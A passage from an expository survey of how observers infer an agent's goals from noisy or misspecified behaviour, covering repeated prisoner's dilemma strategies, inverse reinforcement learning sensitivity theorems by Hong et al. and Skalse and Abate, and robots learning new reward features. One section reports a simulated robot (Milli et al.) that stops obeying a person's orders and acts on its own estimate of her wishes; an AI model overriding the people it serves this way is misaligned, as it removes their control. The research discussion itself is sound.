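In games against programs that didn't belong to such teams, Au and Nau's best version and its partner both cooperated in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit for tat and 55% for the more forgiving variant. Their program cooperated while its partner defected in only 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for the other two. So it maintained cooperation about as well as the forgiving variant and was harder to exploit. But these figures measure the strategy as a whole, not how often it correctly identified a defection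 as deliberate or accidental.

The method depends on the partner following fairly clear rules. Au and Nau say many strategies for this game do, and suggest that this clarity helps players cooperate. A less predictable partner would give the program few firm rules to check.

They also acknowledge that a "hypocrite" could exploit the program by cooperating most of the time and occasionally defecting. If the high-stakes rounds in the 200-round example were far enough apart, the program would treat all 10 of the partner's defections as accidents, because the partner goes back to cooperating after each one and the count returns to zero.

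### What each mistake costs

An observer can mistakenly forgive a deliberate defection or punish an accidental one. Suppose the partner has turned hostile and will defect in every remaining round. If the observer waits until the fifth defection to respond, it cooperates in four rounds when it should have defected. It earns 0 instead of 1 in each, so it loses 4 points by waiting.

Now suppose the partner's defection was an accident, and both players answer every defection with another. They will take turns defecting, and each will earn an average of 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Over 100 more rounds without another accident, the observer will earn 50 fewer points. Another accident might end this cycle, or it might leave both players defecting every time, in which case each would earn 2 points less per round than if they both cooperated.

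At 4 and 50 points, the observer should wait unless it is more than about 93% sure that the partner has turned hostile. With only 20 rounds left, the observer would lose 10 points in a feud, and the threshold drops to about 71%. Au and Nau also concluded that a short period of tolerance was worthwhile, because they had found it hard to restore cooperation once both players were defecting.

Timmermans (2021) notes in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* that the best-performing strategies under noise are generally the most forgiving, but they are also easier to exploit.

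Forgiving a deliberate act can also do much more harm than these figures suggest. If the payoffs in the 20 high-stakes rounds were 50 times larger, a cooperating observer would lose 150 points from each defection compared with mutual cooperation. Over ten defections it would lose 1,500 points, nearly three times what it earned in the other 180 rounds. An observer that judges its partner only by how often the partner defects would miss this, because a 5% error rate seems harmless.

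### Orders that no known goal explains

A robot that takes orders can also look for a missing feature by checking whether any goal on its list could explain each order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In each round, a person orders the robot to do something, and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot fits weights on its known features to her orders, allowing for some error, and does whatever is best according to those weights.

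After a single order, the robot can usually find weights that make the order optimal, so it obeys. But some orders aren't optimal under any weights. Suppose a baking robot measures only the size and sweetness of its cakes. It can make a small, plain cake, a medium, fairly sweet one, or a large, very sweet one, with equal steps in size and sweetness. A person who likes both qualities should order the large cake, and one who dislikes both should order the small one. No weights make the medium cake better than both of the others. If the person orders it anyway, she may care about something the robot doesn't measure, such as the price.

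Milli and colleagues had their robot obey the first ten orders while it checked whether its list of features was complete. For each order, it calculated what it would have done if it had received only that order. If it would have disobeyed too often, it concluded that its list was probably missing a feature and kept obeying. Otherwise, it began to act on its own estimate of what the person wanted.

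When features were missing, this robot achieved more for the person than one that relied on its own estimate from the start, and it did just as well when none were missing. The test used only simulated people and randomly generated features, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with real orders.

The method is also likely to miss small gaps in the list of features because, as with β, a missing feature is harder to detect when the list is longer. If the robot knows only one feature, only the options with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be optimal, so it will be unable to explain many orders. But in the simulation, which used ten actions and ten features, a robot that knows nine features can almost always find weights that make any given action the best. It could therefore explain almost every order individually and would rarely detect that the tenth feature was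 missing.

An order the robot can't explain could also be a mistake. If the robot knows only a few features and the person often makes mistakes, the robot may conclude that a feature is missing even though its list is complete. Checking for a pattern would help it tell mistakes from missing features. If she orders the medium cake only on days when the large one is expensive, she probably isn't ordering it by mistake.

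### Patterns with other causes

The observer can find a pattern only in what it has recorded. If it kept no record of the stakes, the 10 defections would still look like random errors. The partner could also defect on purpose but choose the rounds by rolling dice, which would leave no pattern even in perfect records.

Recording more variables makes it more likely that one will match the partner's behaviour by chance. Suppose only four of the 10 defections had fallen in the high-stakes rounds. The probability of at least four doing so by chance is about 1%, which might convince an observer that had planned in advance to check the stakes. But if it had checked 100 unrelated variables, it would have had about a 63% chance of finding at least one pattern this strong. The original pattern is so improbable that even a search through a billion variables would have had less than a 1% chance of finding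 one like it. For weaker patterns, the observer can form a hypothesis from the rounds so far and test it on new rounds.

Testing the same model repeatedly also causes false alarms. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm calculates a new p-value after each action. An observer that rejects its model the first time the p-value falls below the cut-off will reject correct models more often than one that tests only once.

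A genuine pattern doesn't prove that a goal is missing. If the high-stakes rounds were the last 20 of the game, the partner might have been tired. Habits can also cause patterns. A man who has changed jobs may still turn towards his old office, but only on weekday mornings. The woman who misses her turning in fog makes nine out of ten of her wrong turns on foggy mornings. In each case, the errors are unevenly spread, but that doesn't show that the agent wanted the result.

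The observer can rule out some of these explanations by changing the situation. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes testing what an algorithmic system believes in a similar way, by changing its inputs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In the repeated game, the observer could toss a coin before each round to decide whether the stakes will be high, so that high-stakes rounds would be about as common when the partner is fresh as when it is tired. If the defections still followed the stakes, tiredness couldn't explain them, but the partner might still be defecting by mistake more often under pressure.

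The observer also needs to know which goals to look for. In *Trilemma* (2026), language-model agents each acted for one employee and could read what the other agents posted. In 62 runs, the agent of one data scientist considered whether the other data scientist might secretly not want to work with a colleague, Bob. It usually got the idea from its own employee's secret. An agent can come up with a missing goal this way before any pattern has appeared, but it would still need to check its guess against what the other data scientist's agent did.

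## How far off is the inferred goal when the model of behaviour is slightly wrong?

An observer can have the true goal among its candidates and still infer a wrong one if it misjudges how the agent turns goals into actions. Suppose an agent can have a prize worth 1 now or a prize worth 1.5 in five steps. Its discount factor is 0.85, so a prize loses 15% of its value to the agent with each step of waiting. The later prize is worth only 0.85⁵ × 1.5 = 0.67 to it now, so it takes the first. An observer that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 expects the agent to wait five steps for any prize worth more than 1 / 0.95⁵ = 1.29, so it wrongly concludes that the later prize is worth less than that.

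If the agent is noisy, the observer can work out the exact value of the later prize. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 waits for the later prize 42% of the time. An observer that knows β and the value of the first prize can solve for the value that would produce this percentage.

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred value of the later prize |
|---|---|
| 0.85 (correct) | 1.50 |
| 0.86 | 1.41 |
| 0.90 | 1.13 |
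| 0.95 | 0.86 |

In the bottom row, the observer thinks the later prize is worth less than the first. If someone offered the agent both prizes at once, the observer would wrongly expect it to take the first. But a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the inferred value.

Researchers disagree about how much a small error in the model of behaviour affects the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, argue that a better model usually gives a better estimate of the goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that even a tiny error in the model can ruin the estimate.

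### One quirk in the wrong place

Hong and colleagues describe a goal by a set of parameters θ, such as the weights on a list of features. Their observer picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and the error in the inferred goal by its squared distance from the true goal.

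Their first theorem is pessimistic. Take any problem in which actions vary continuously, any behavioural model, any set of observed actions, and any ε above zero, however small. Then there is an agent whose choices diverge from the model by less than ε in every situation and for every goal, but for which

‖inferred θ − true θ‖² > ½ × (width of the parameter space)²

Each observed action was also the agent's most likely one, so the observer hasn't just been unlucky with rare actions.

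The abstract calls these errors "arbitrarily large", although they can't exceed the width of the parameter space. The factor of ½ is also too large when the inferred θ lies in the middle of an interval, because no true θ is then more than half the width away and the squared error is at most a quarter of the squared width. But even with a factor of ¼, the error doesn't shrink as the model improves.

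Hong and colleagues illustrate the theorem with something like a dial that a person can set anywhere between 0 and 1. She likes low settings if θ is near 0 and high settings if it is near 1. The observer assumes she is a Boltzmann agent, which is correct except when her θ is very close to 0. In that case, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within one tiny region near the top. If that region is a trillionth of the dial wide, she lands in it about 6 times in 10,000, so the model describes her almost perfectly. But if the observer sees only one setting, and it is in this region, it will wrongly conclude that she likes high settings.

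This case meets the requirement that observed actions be the most likely ones, because no other setting on the dial has a higher probability density. She still nearly always chooses a different one.

Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice. To construct it, they had to place the agent's quirk at exactly the actions the observer happened to see, while leaving almost identical actions very improbable. A real bias, such as impatience, would affect similar actions in similar ways.

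### When the error stays in proportion

Their second theorem rules out such quirks by assuming strong log-concavity. Take the logarithm of an action's probability and plot it against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number c. If this holds for every action in every situation, then on average over possible datasets

‖inferred θ − true θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

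The average divergence covers only the true goal and the situations the agent visits, so errors about other situations do not increase it.

With unlimited data, the observer's average log-likelihood peaks at the inferred θ. At the true θ, it is lower by at most the divergence, because no θ predicts the agent better than the agent's own choice probabilities do. If the average log-likelihood curves downward at a rate of at least c, it must fall by at least (c/2) × d² at a distance d from its peak. So d² is at most 2/c times the divergence. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the agent and the observer's model, but this version of the argument needs it only for the model.

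In the prize example, suppose the observer knows that the later prize is worth between 0 and 3. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.95, c is about 0.10 and the divergence is 0.030, so the inferred value can be off by at most 0.78. The actual error is 0.64. If it assumes a factor of 0.86 instead, the limit drops to 0.095 and the actual error to 0.085.

The guarantee is weaker for very reliable agents. At the fork in the road with β = 1, c is 0.105 if the café and the library differ in value by at most 2. If they can differ by up to 5, c falls to 0.0066, and the limit on the squared error becomes about 16 times higher. A woman who turns left 99.3% of the time would hardly change her behaviour if she liked the café even more, so a tiny error about her choices can correspond to a large error about her preferences.

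Hong and colleagues give an intuitive reading of log-concavity, which is that making chocolate more rewarding should never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. But they also found that the condition fails in a simple grid of nine cells, where going up from the centre is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. An observer that sees the agent go up can explain the move with either range, and a slight change to its model of the agent's behaviour could switch its inference from one range to the other.

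They also derive limits on the divergence for two common biases. For a wrong discount factor, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true factors. A similar formula covers wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. Both limits shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be extremely loose. For the prize example with factors of 0.95 and 0.85, the formula gives 160, while the actual divergence is 0.03.

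### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

In 2022, Hong and colleagues tested agents with several biases to find out whether the error in the inferred goal stays in proportion to the error in the model of behaviour. In three small gridworlds, an agent could either head for a distant goal past pools of lava or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a different direction from the one the agent chose. The observer had to infer how much the distant goal was worth. The true value was 3, and the observer considered 64 values between 1 and 4.

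Some agents underestimated how often they would slip, which made them too willing to risk the lava. Others discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint. The observer assumed they were all noisily optimal. In each case, the error in the inferred value grew at most linearly with the divergence. In one gridworld, the error rose particularly fast as the agent's beliefs about slipping got worse, but so did the divergence.

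The next experiments used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their engines, and others hadn't finished learning the game. Again, the observer made smaller errors when the players behaved more like its model.

Finally, ten people played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate all ten and used it as a stand-in for a human player. They started with a nearly optimal player as the observer's model and gradually blended it with the imitator. As the model became more human, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could cause a large error in the goal.

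These results are encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number in each experiment, and a different value for the distant goal or a different position for the pad usually calls for visibly different behaviour. Blending the model with the imitator also guaranteed that the model approached the right answer in a straight line, which real improvements may not do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment by Skalse and Abate, cites further support from experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021, in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred goal and reducing the misspecification reduced those errors.

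### When two goals count as the same

Measuring the error in an inferred goal requires deciding which differences between goals matter. Skalse and Abate (2023) use two standards. The looser one requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stricter one requires the two functions to rank all policies in the same order.

They prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The simplest is to multiply every reward by the same positive number.

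Another change, called potential shaping, gives the agent extra reward and later takes away a larger amount to offset discounting. Suppose a woman with a discount factor of 0.85 gains 8.5 when she enters a park and loses 10 when she leaves it one step later. When she enters, the future loss is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 to her, so the gain and loss cancel out. The arbitrary function v(s) in the formula by Cao and colleagues, which allowed so many reward functions to fit one policy, is a case of potential shaping.

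The remaining change moves reward between the possible results of a single action without changing the average. For example, it could replace a coin toss for 2 or nothing with a guaranteed reward of 1. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next situation.

They call a behavioural model robust to a certain kind of agent if an observer using the model infers from the agent's policy a reward function equivalent to the agent's own, whatever the agent's goal is. The definition also requires that the agent never follow a policy that is impossible under the model, and that the observer infer an equivalent reward function when the model is correct. The table shows what the three standard models are robust to.

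| Behavioural model | Still finds the right optimal policies if | Still ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | there is no error at all | never, except in trivial cases |
| Boltzmann | the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | only β is wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | a condition holds that is hard to put in words | only α is wrong |

The conditions for the Boltzmann model are exact, so any other departure from it will mislead the observer about some goal.

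To see the difference between the two standards, suppose a woman chooses each morning between a café worth 3 to her, a library worth 2, and an office worth 0. She goes to the café on 90% of mornings and to each of the other places on 5%, because she makes small and large mistakes equally often. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that she likes the café best. But it infers that she likes the library and the office equally, so if the café closes, it will be as likely to take her to the office as to the library.

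The woman who misses her turning in fog doesn't meet the condition for even the looser standard, because on foggy mornings she usually takes the worse road.

### Setting β wrongly

According to the table, an observer can use any positive β and still rank all policies correctly, because a wrong β only rescales the rewards it infers.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains why many other models should tolerate a similar error. Suppose an agent's behaviour changes smoothly with its rewards but doesn't depend on their overall size. Shrinking all its rewards towards zero would then leave its behaviour unchanged, so the agent would have to act as if it had no rewards. In any useful smooth model, the overall size of the rewards must therefore affect behaviour, usually because larger rewards make the agent more reliable. The observer can then mistake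 a difference in reliability for a difference in the size of the rewards, which doesn't affect the ranking.

This guarantee holds only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. In the two-prize example, suppose the observer knows the correct discount factor and that the first prize is worth 1. If it assumes β = 0.5 when the true value is 1, it infers that the later prize is worth 0.75. If it assumes β = 2, it infers 1.88. Both estimates correctly imply that the agent would rather have the first prize now than the later prize in five steps. But if both prizes become available immediately, the observer that assumed β = 0.5 will wrongly choose the first.

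The guarantee also requires the observer to know the agent's exact policy, which would take unlimited data. Suppose a woman with β = 1 wants to go to the café, which she values at 1 more than the library, and the observer watches her for only five mornings. She has a 12% chance of turning towards the library on most of them. If she does so on three mornings, an observer that assumes β = 1 will favour the library by 2.7 to 1, but one that assumes β = 5 will favour it by 148 to 1. An observer that assumes β = 0.2 will favour the library by only 1.2 to 1, but will also be slow to learn from good evidence.

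With little data, it is therefore riskier to overestimate β than to underestimate it.

### A distance between goals

Under both standards in the 2023 paper, any difference in ranking counts as a failure, however small. Skalse and Abate suggested at the time that nearly correct assumptions about discounting and dynamics would presumably lead to nearly correct rankings. Their 2024 paper tests this idea with STARC, a distance between reward functions.

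To calculate it, one first removes the differences that don't affect the ranking. Among all the versions of a reward function that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, one picks the version with the smallest overall size. One then rescales it to length one. If s₁ and s₂ are the results for two reward functions, the distance is

d = ½ × ‖s₁ − s₂‖

This distance is the sine of half the angle between them. A distance of 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions at a distance of 0.5 as nearly at right angles, meaning almost unrelated. By their formula, a right angle gives 0.71, and 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

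For the woman with three destinations, subtracting the average turns the true values of 3, 2 and 0 into 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67. The observer's estimate, in which the library and the office tie for last, becomes proportional to 2, −1 and −1. The angle between the two is 41 degrees, so the distance is 0.35.

The distance limits how much harm acting on the inferred goal can do. If someone replaces one policy with another that is at least as good under the inferred reward function, the true loss is at most a constant times the distance, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Some such replacement always loses at least another constant times the distance. In the example, the observer sees no difference between taking the woman to the library and taking her to the office, but the office is worse for her by 2 out of a possible 3.

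In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate use this distance to describe every error that the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models tolerate. The inferred goal is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true one exactly when the agent behaves as the model would predict for some goal within ε of its own. An agent's bias therefore causes only a small error in the inferred goal if it affects behaviour in the same way as a slight change of goal.

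### A slight change in behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that a model can tolerate every agent whose behaviour is close to what it predicts only if goals that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. If the inferred goal is to be off by at most ε whenever the policy is off by at most δ, any two goals more than ε apart must lead to policies more than δ apart.

They then prove that no continuous behavioural model meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. The proof covers the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models, with the difference between policies measured by ordinary distance or a similar measure.

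The fork in the road shows why. With β = 1, a woman who values the café at 0.01 more than the library turns left on 50.25% of mornings, and one who values the library at 0.01 more turns left on 49.75%. The distance between these two goals is 1, the maximum, but an error of half a percentage point in the predicted behaviour is enough to mistake one for the other. An observer would need about 160,000 mornings to distinguish 50.25% from an even split by two standard errors.

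Excluding very small rewards wouldn't be enough. Suppose the café is worth 100.01 and the library 100, or the other way round. Both reward functions are large and nearly identical, but they rank the two places in opposite orders. Requiring a minimum difference between the two places' rewards would help in this example. If they always differed by at least 1, the woman would turn left on at least 73% of mornings or at most 27%, so a small error could not reverse the conclusion.

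The longer treatment acknowledges that its proof of this theorem shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. At the fork, the woman would also lose only 0.01 from the mistake. STARC still rates it as the worst possible error because 0.01 is the most she could lose.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor γ₁ when the true one is γ₂, and the behavioural model ignores potential shaping, as all three standard models do. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer's error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are. This result doesn't depend on tiny rewards, and it holds in every environment where actions make some difference to what happens next.

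They explain the theorem with an agent that can reach its destination directly or through one intermediate stop. Suppose the stop is a park, and consider two women with a discount factor of 0.85. One gains 850 when she enters the park and loses 1,000 when she leaves a step later. The other loses 850 on entering and gains 1,000 on leaving. After discounting, the two amounts cancel out for both women, so if they are otherwise alike, they behave identically and the observer must infer the same goal for both.

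If someone evaluates the two women's goals with a discount factor of 0.86, the amounts no longer cancel out. A visit to the park is then worth −10 to the first woman and +10 to the second. With even larger amounts, this difference outweighs everything else they care about, and their goals become almost exact opposites. The distance between the goals is then close to 1, so any single estimate must be at least about 0.5 from one of them. Evaluating the goals with the true factor of 0.85 doesn't solve the problem, because the observer can't distinguish between goals that differ only by amounts that cancel out at 0.86 but not at 0.85.

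A real observer would rarely know the discount factor this precisely. Skalse and Abate point out that studies of how people discount the future give a fairly wide range of estimates. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, which explained why Alice kept putting off her paper.

But the hidden rewards in this example have to grow as the observer's error shrinks. To change the value of visiting the park by 1, the loss on leaving must be 10 if the discount factors differ by 0.1, 100 if they differ by 0.01, and 1,000 if they differ by 0.001. If the observer knew that no such loss could exceed 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could change the park's value by at most 0.1. That could reverse a decision only if the options were close in value.

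### Slightly wrong beliefs about what actions lead to

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for an observer that is wrong about the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities of what happens after each action. If S′-redistribution doesn't change the behaviour the model predicts, any error in these probabilities, even for one action in one situation, removes the guarantee that the distance between the inferred goal and the true goal is below 0.5.

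In one of their examples, an agent moves around a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and it slips in the same way in the other directions. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these rightward moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both. If leftward moves earn the same amounts with the opposite sign, the agent will behave identically under the two reward functions. On a grid that isn't slippery, though, it would go right under the first and left under the second.

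An observer therefore can't assume that a goal it inferred on the slippery grid will be right on the other one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this is true even if the behavioural model is perfect. Reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can be at a distance of 1 from each other, or arbitrarily close to 1, after any change in the dynamics.

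Skalse and Abate also mention a 2021 study by Viano and colleagues, who proposed an algorithm to reduce the errors caused by wrong dynamics.

### Options the agent did not have

The observer can also be wrong about which actions were available. Suppose the woman who wants coffee turns left towards the café on 99% of mornings when that road is open, but roadworks close it on 40% of mornings and the observer doesn't notice. She turns left on 59% of all mornings. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 infers that she values the café 0.38 more than the library, when the true difference is 4.6. If the road is closed on 60% of mornings, she turns left on only 40%, and the observer concludes that she prefers the library.

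The second estimate is at the maximum distance of 1 from the truth, although the woman almost never made a mistake. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that wrong assumptions about an agent's options can be catastrophic. Such an assumption is not always a slight error in the model of behaviour, because a closed road can completely change what the agent does.

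### Why the two groups disagree

The two groups' theorems don't contradict each other, because the groups measure error differently. The parameters for the woman who slightly prefers the café and the woman who slightly prefers the library differ by only 0.02, so Hong and colleagues would count mistaking one for the other as a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible error. But multiplying every reward by 100 changes the parameters greatly and leaves the STARC distance at 0.

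Hong and colleagues acknowledge that distance between parameters is an imperfect measure, and suggest using EPIC, a measure by Gleave and colleagues, in future work. Skalse and Abate rejected EPIC because S′-redistribution can change the EPIC distance almost as much as possible. Under EPIC, even a correct standard model would have no useful guarantee.

The two groups also differ on whether a single reward function fits the data best. Hong and colleagues assume that one does, because they regard ambiguity as a separate question from sensitivity. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best reward function, and in their work ambiguity is the main reason why small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics can matter so much.

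Strong log-concavity excludes the same ambiguity. If a woman gains 850 on entering the park and loses 1,000 on leaving, doubling both amounts doesn't change her behaviour. The likelihood is flat in that direction, so c is zero and the limit on the error is infinite. In the prize example, only the value of the later prize was unknown, so no hidden pair of rewards could cancel out and the error stayed in proportion.

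Skalse and Abate call log-concavity an opaque condition and criticise Hong and colleagues for not establishing whether it usually holds. Hong and colleagues warn about this themselves. Someone who relies on their limit when the condition fails could infer a catastrophically wrong goal without knowing it.

The theorems of Skalse and Abate, by contrast, describe the worst case. If the observer could confuse even one pair of goals, the guarantee fails, even if the observer would be nearly right about most goals. Skalse and Abate note that their framework can give a more reassuring result if the true goal probably belongs to a smaller set and the observer searches within that set. For example, if the agent gets a reward from only one specific step, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, so an error in it can be harmless.

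Neither group can guarantee that a nearly correct goal will work well in a new environment. Hong and colleagues measured distance between parameters partly because, in some environments, a small difference between reward functions can cause a large difference in performance.

### If the true goal is not on the list

All of these theorems assume that the true goal is among the candidates. Skalse and Abate let the observer consider a limited set of reward functions, but that set must include the true one. Hong and colleagues assume that some θ in their parameter space is correct.

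Their second theorem can still bound the error in the weights of the listed features if we treat the missing goal as a quirk of behaviour. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1 each to keeping a cup away from a laptop and keeping it away from a person. One path is always one unit farther from both, so with β = 1 the agent takes it 88% of the time. An observer that doesn't know about the person infers a weight of 2 for the laptop. If the observer considers weights between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.067, so the inferred weight can be off by at most 1.13. The actual error is 1.

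This limit applies only to the weight on the laptop, not to the missing goal. It also depends on how much the missing goal changes the agent's behaviour, which the observer can't calculate without knowing what the agent would have done otherwise.

Skalse and Abate's framework is harder to apply because it requires every policy the agent could follow to be possible under the observer's model, and a missing goal often violates this requirement. The agent that always protected the person took the path farther from the laptop on 90% of trips in one room and 10% in the other. No single weight on the laptop can produce both percentages, so the theorems don't determine what the observer will infer.

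An observer that considers every possible reward function won't leave out the true goal. But its candidates will then include reward functions with the hidden gains and losses that make a slightly wrong discount factor so damaging. A short list of features can exclude these, and Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidates for this reason. They add that this isn't straightforward, because the restricted set must still contain the true goal.

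## What can an observer do once it suspects a missing goal?

Suppose a robot can't explain why a person has just pushed its arm. It could learn less from the push, ask her what she meant, add candidate goals until one fits, or look for a mistake she made that would explain the push. Each response assumes that something different has gone wrong, and the robot has to choose one before it knows which assumption is right.

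| Response | What it assumes | What it costs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn less | The known features are good enough to carry on with | The person has to repeat herself | The robot ignores the one thing it lacks |
| Stop and ask | The person knows what she wants and can convey it | Her time | She can't answer, or the push was an accident |
| Add candidate goals | The odd action served a goal | More data and computing time | The robot turns a mistake into a goal |
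| Model the error | The goal is on the list and the mistake has a pattern | Knowledge of how people err | The robot turns a goal into a mistake |

### When ignoring the push is the mistake

The update that discounts unexplained corrections keeps a robot from learning something false, but it doesn't help the robot learn anything new. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop, at the risk of a spill, until a person pushes it away. If the robot has no feature for the distance to the laptop, then even if it can detect missing features perfectly, it will only disregard the push and carry the cup over the laptop again on the next trip.

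Over 100 trips, she would have to push the arm 100 times, and the laptop would be unprotected whenever she left the room. Repeated pushes in the same place are also unlikely to be accidents, but a robot that scores each push separately will give the hundredth the same low β as the first. It could instead count the pushes, as Au and Nau's program counted defections, and ask for help once there are too many.

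### Teaching a new feature

The robot that Bobu and colleagues built asks for help when the fitted β for a push falls below a threshold. It could ask for demonstrations of the whole task and fit a reward function to them with a neural network, which needs no list of features. But many reward functions fit a few demonstrations, and they can differ in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. A demonstration also mixes what matters to the person with how she weighs it against everything else.

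So the robot asks for *feature traces*, movements during which the missing feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person puts the robot's arm above the laptop and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in other directions and from other heights. These traces include positions that a good demonstration would avoid, such as those right above the laptop.

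A neural network φ then learns to give every position a number between 0 and 1. The robot takes each pair of positions on a trace and trains the network to rate the earlier one higher, using

P(s rated above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, so it allows for an unsteady hand. The robot also assumes that all traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value, which adds a comparison for each pair of starting points and each pair of end points. Traces in the experiments had 39 positions on average. Ten traces of that length give 7,410 comparisons within traces and 90 between them. A handful of movements can therefore train a network, although neighbouring positions on the same trace are hardly independent evidence.

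The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then uses the push it couldn't explain earlier to update the weight.

In the first tests, someone familiar with the method taught a real seven-joint arm six features, such as the angle of the cup and the distance from a person. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones across 10,000 positions, including many far from the traces. The network learned the hardest feature, which penalised passing between two objects, only roughly. It also picked up accidental correlations in its input, so the researchers trained it on positions alone or on angles alone, a choice that a robot in someone's home might not be able to make.

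Bobu and colleagues then compared feature traces with demonstrations on three tasks, each with one missing feature. Both methods started with the other features, and the demonstrations contained more positions than the traces. The reward functions learned with traces were closer to the true ones at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). They also produced better movements between 100 random pairs of start and end points (p = 0.0001).

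Twelve people taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out tests with the real arm. Their features were far more accurate than an untrained network's (p < 0.0001). They did not differ significantly from the experts' features (p = 0.0964), but a study with 12 people could easily miss a difference. Reward functions built on these features still beat those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001), although experts supplied the corrections used to set the weights.

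All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show whether someone who has just pushed a robot away can work out which feature she had in mind. Bobu and colleagues think it is fair to assume that she knows what she was trying to correct, but they acknowledge that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to teach this way. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test in which people give a push that the robot's existing features can't account for and then choose for themselves which new feature to teach it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to a setting where the person teaches each feature before she demonstrates the task, so she has to know in advance what the robot lacks.

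After learning the new feature, the robot updates the weight without fitting β again to check whether the feature explains the push. If the person had only bumped into the arm, the robot would still ask her for a feature and might then give it some weight. Her next push tests the feature, because the robot will score that push using the list that includes it. If β is low again when she pushes the arm away from the laptop, the robot has probably learned the wrong feature.

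### Proposing goals without a short list

A robot could also come up with new candidate goals itself. The danger, as with an observer that allows every reward function, is that some candidate will fit behaviour that serves no goal. Suppose an agent makes ten left-or-right choices by tossing a coin, and each candidate goal makes its own independent prediction of all ten. The chance that at least one candidate gets them all right is 0.3% with three candidates and 55% with 807. A candidate that fit by luck would also predict the next ten tosses in only about one case in 1,000, so new candidates, like the patterns in the repeated game, should be tested on fresh data.

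Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied how people think of goals in a game called Block Words. An observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses which word they are spelling. The blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 English words, too many for a person to check each one against every move. The researchers' algorithm keeps only a few guesses, sometimes just two, and does the following after each move:

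1. It completes a partial word, usually the one on the latest tower, to get new guesses.
2. For each new guess, it simulates how someone spelling that word would have played from the beginning. The guess gets a high weight if the word is common and the moves so far make sense for it. The algorithm then divides this weight by the probability of proposing the guess in step 1, so that easily suggested words don't get an unfair advantage.
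3. It multiplies the weight of each older guess by the probability of the latest move under that guess.
4. It draws a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights, and drops the rest.

Suppose the player puts "i" on top of "nk", which suggests "pink", and then puts "t" on top of "p". "Pink" is still a natural way to complete "ink", but a player spelling it would now have to take the "t" off again. With β = 1, the value that fitted people best, a move that makes the shortest plan two steps longer is about one-seventh as probable as the best move. The observer can therefore test a new guess against all the earlier moves and then against each later one.

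The researchers showed 16 rounds to 100 people, with 50 people seeing each round. They measured how much the algorithm's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two guesses at a time, the overlap was 0.35. It was 0.31 for exact inference over every possible word and at most 0.32 for completing words without considering whether the moves made sense. The overlap between two halves of the human group was 0.44. The algorithm gave the true word an average probability of 15% with two guesses and 18% with ten.

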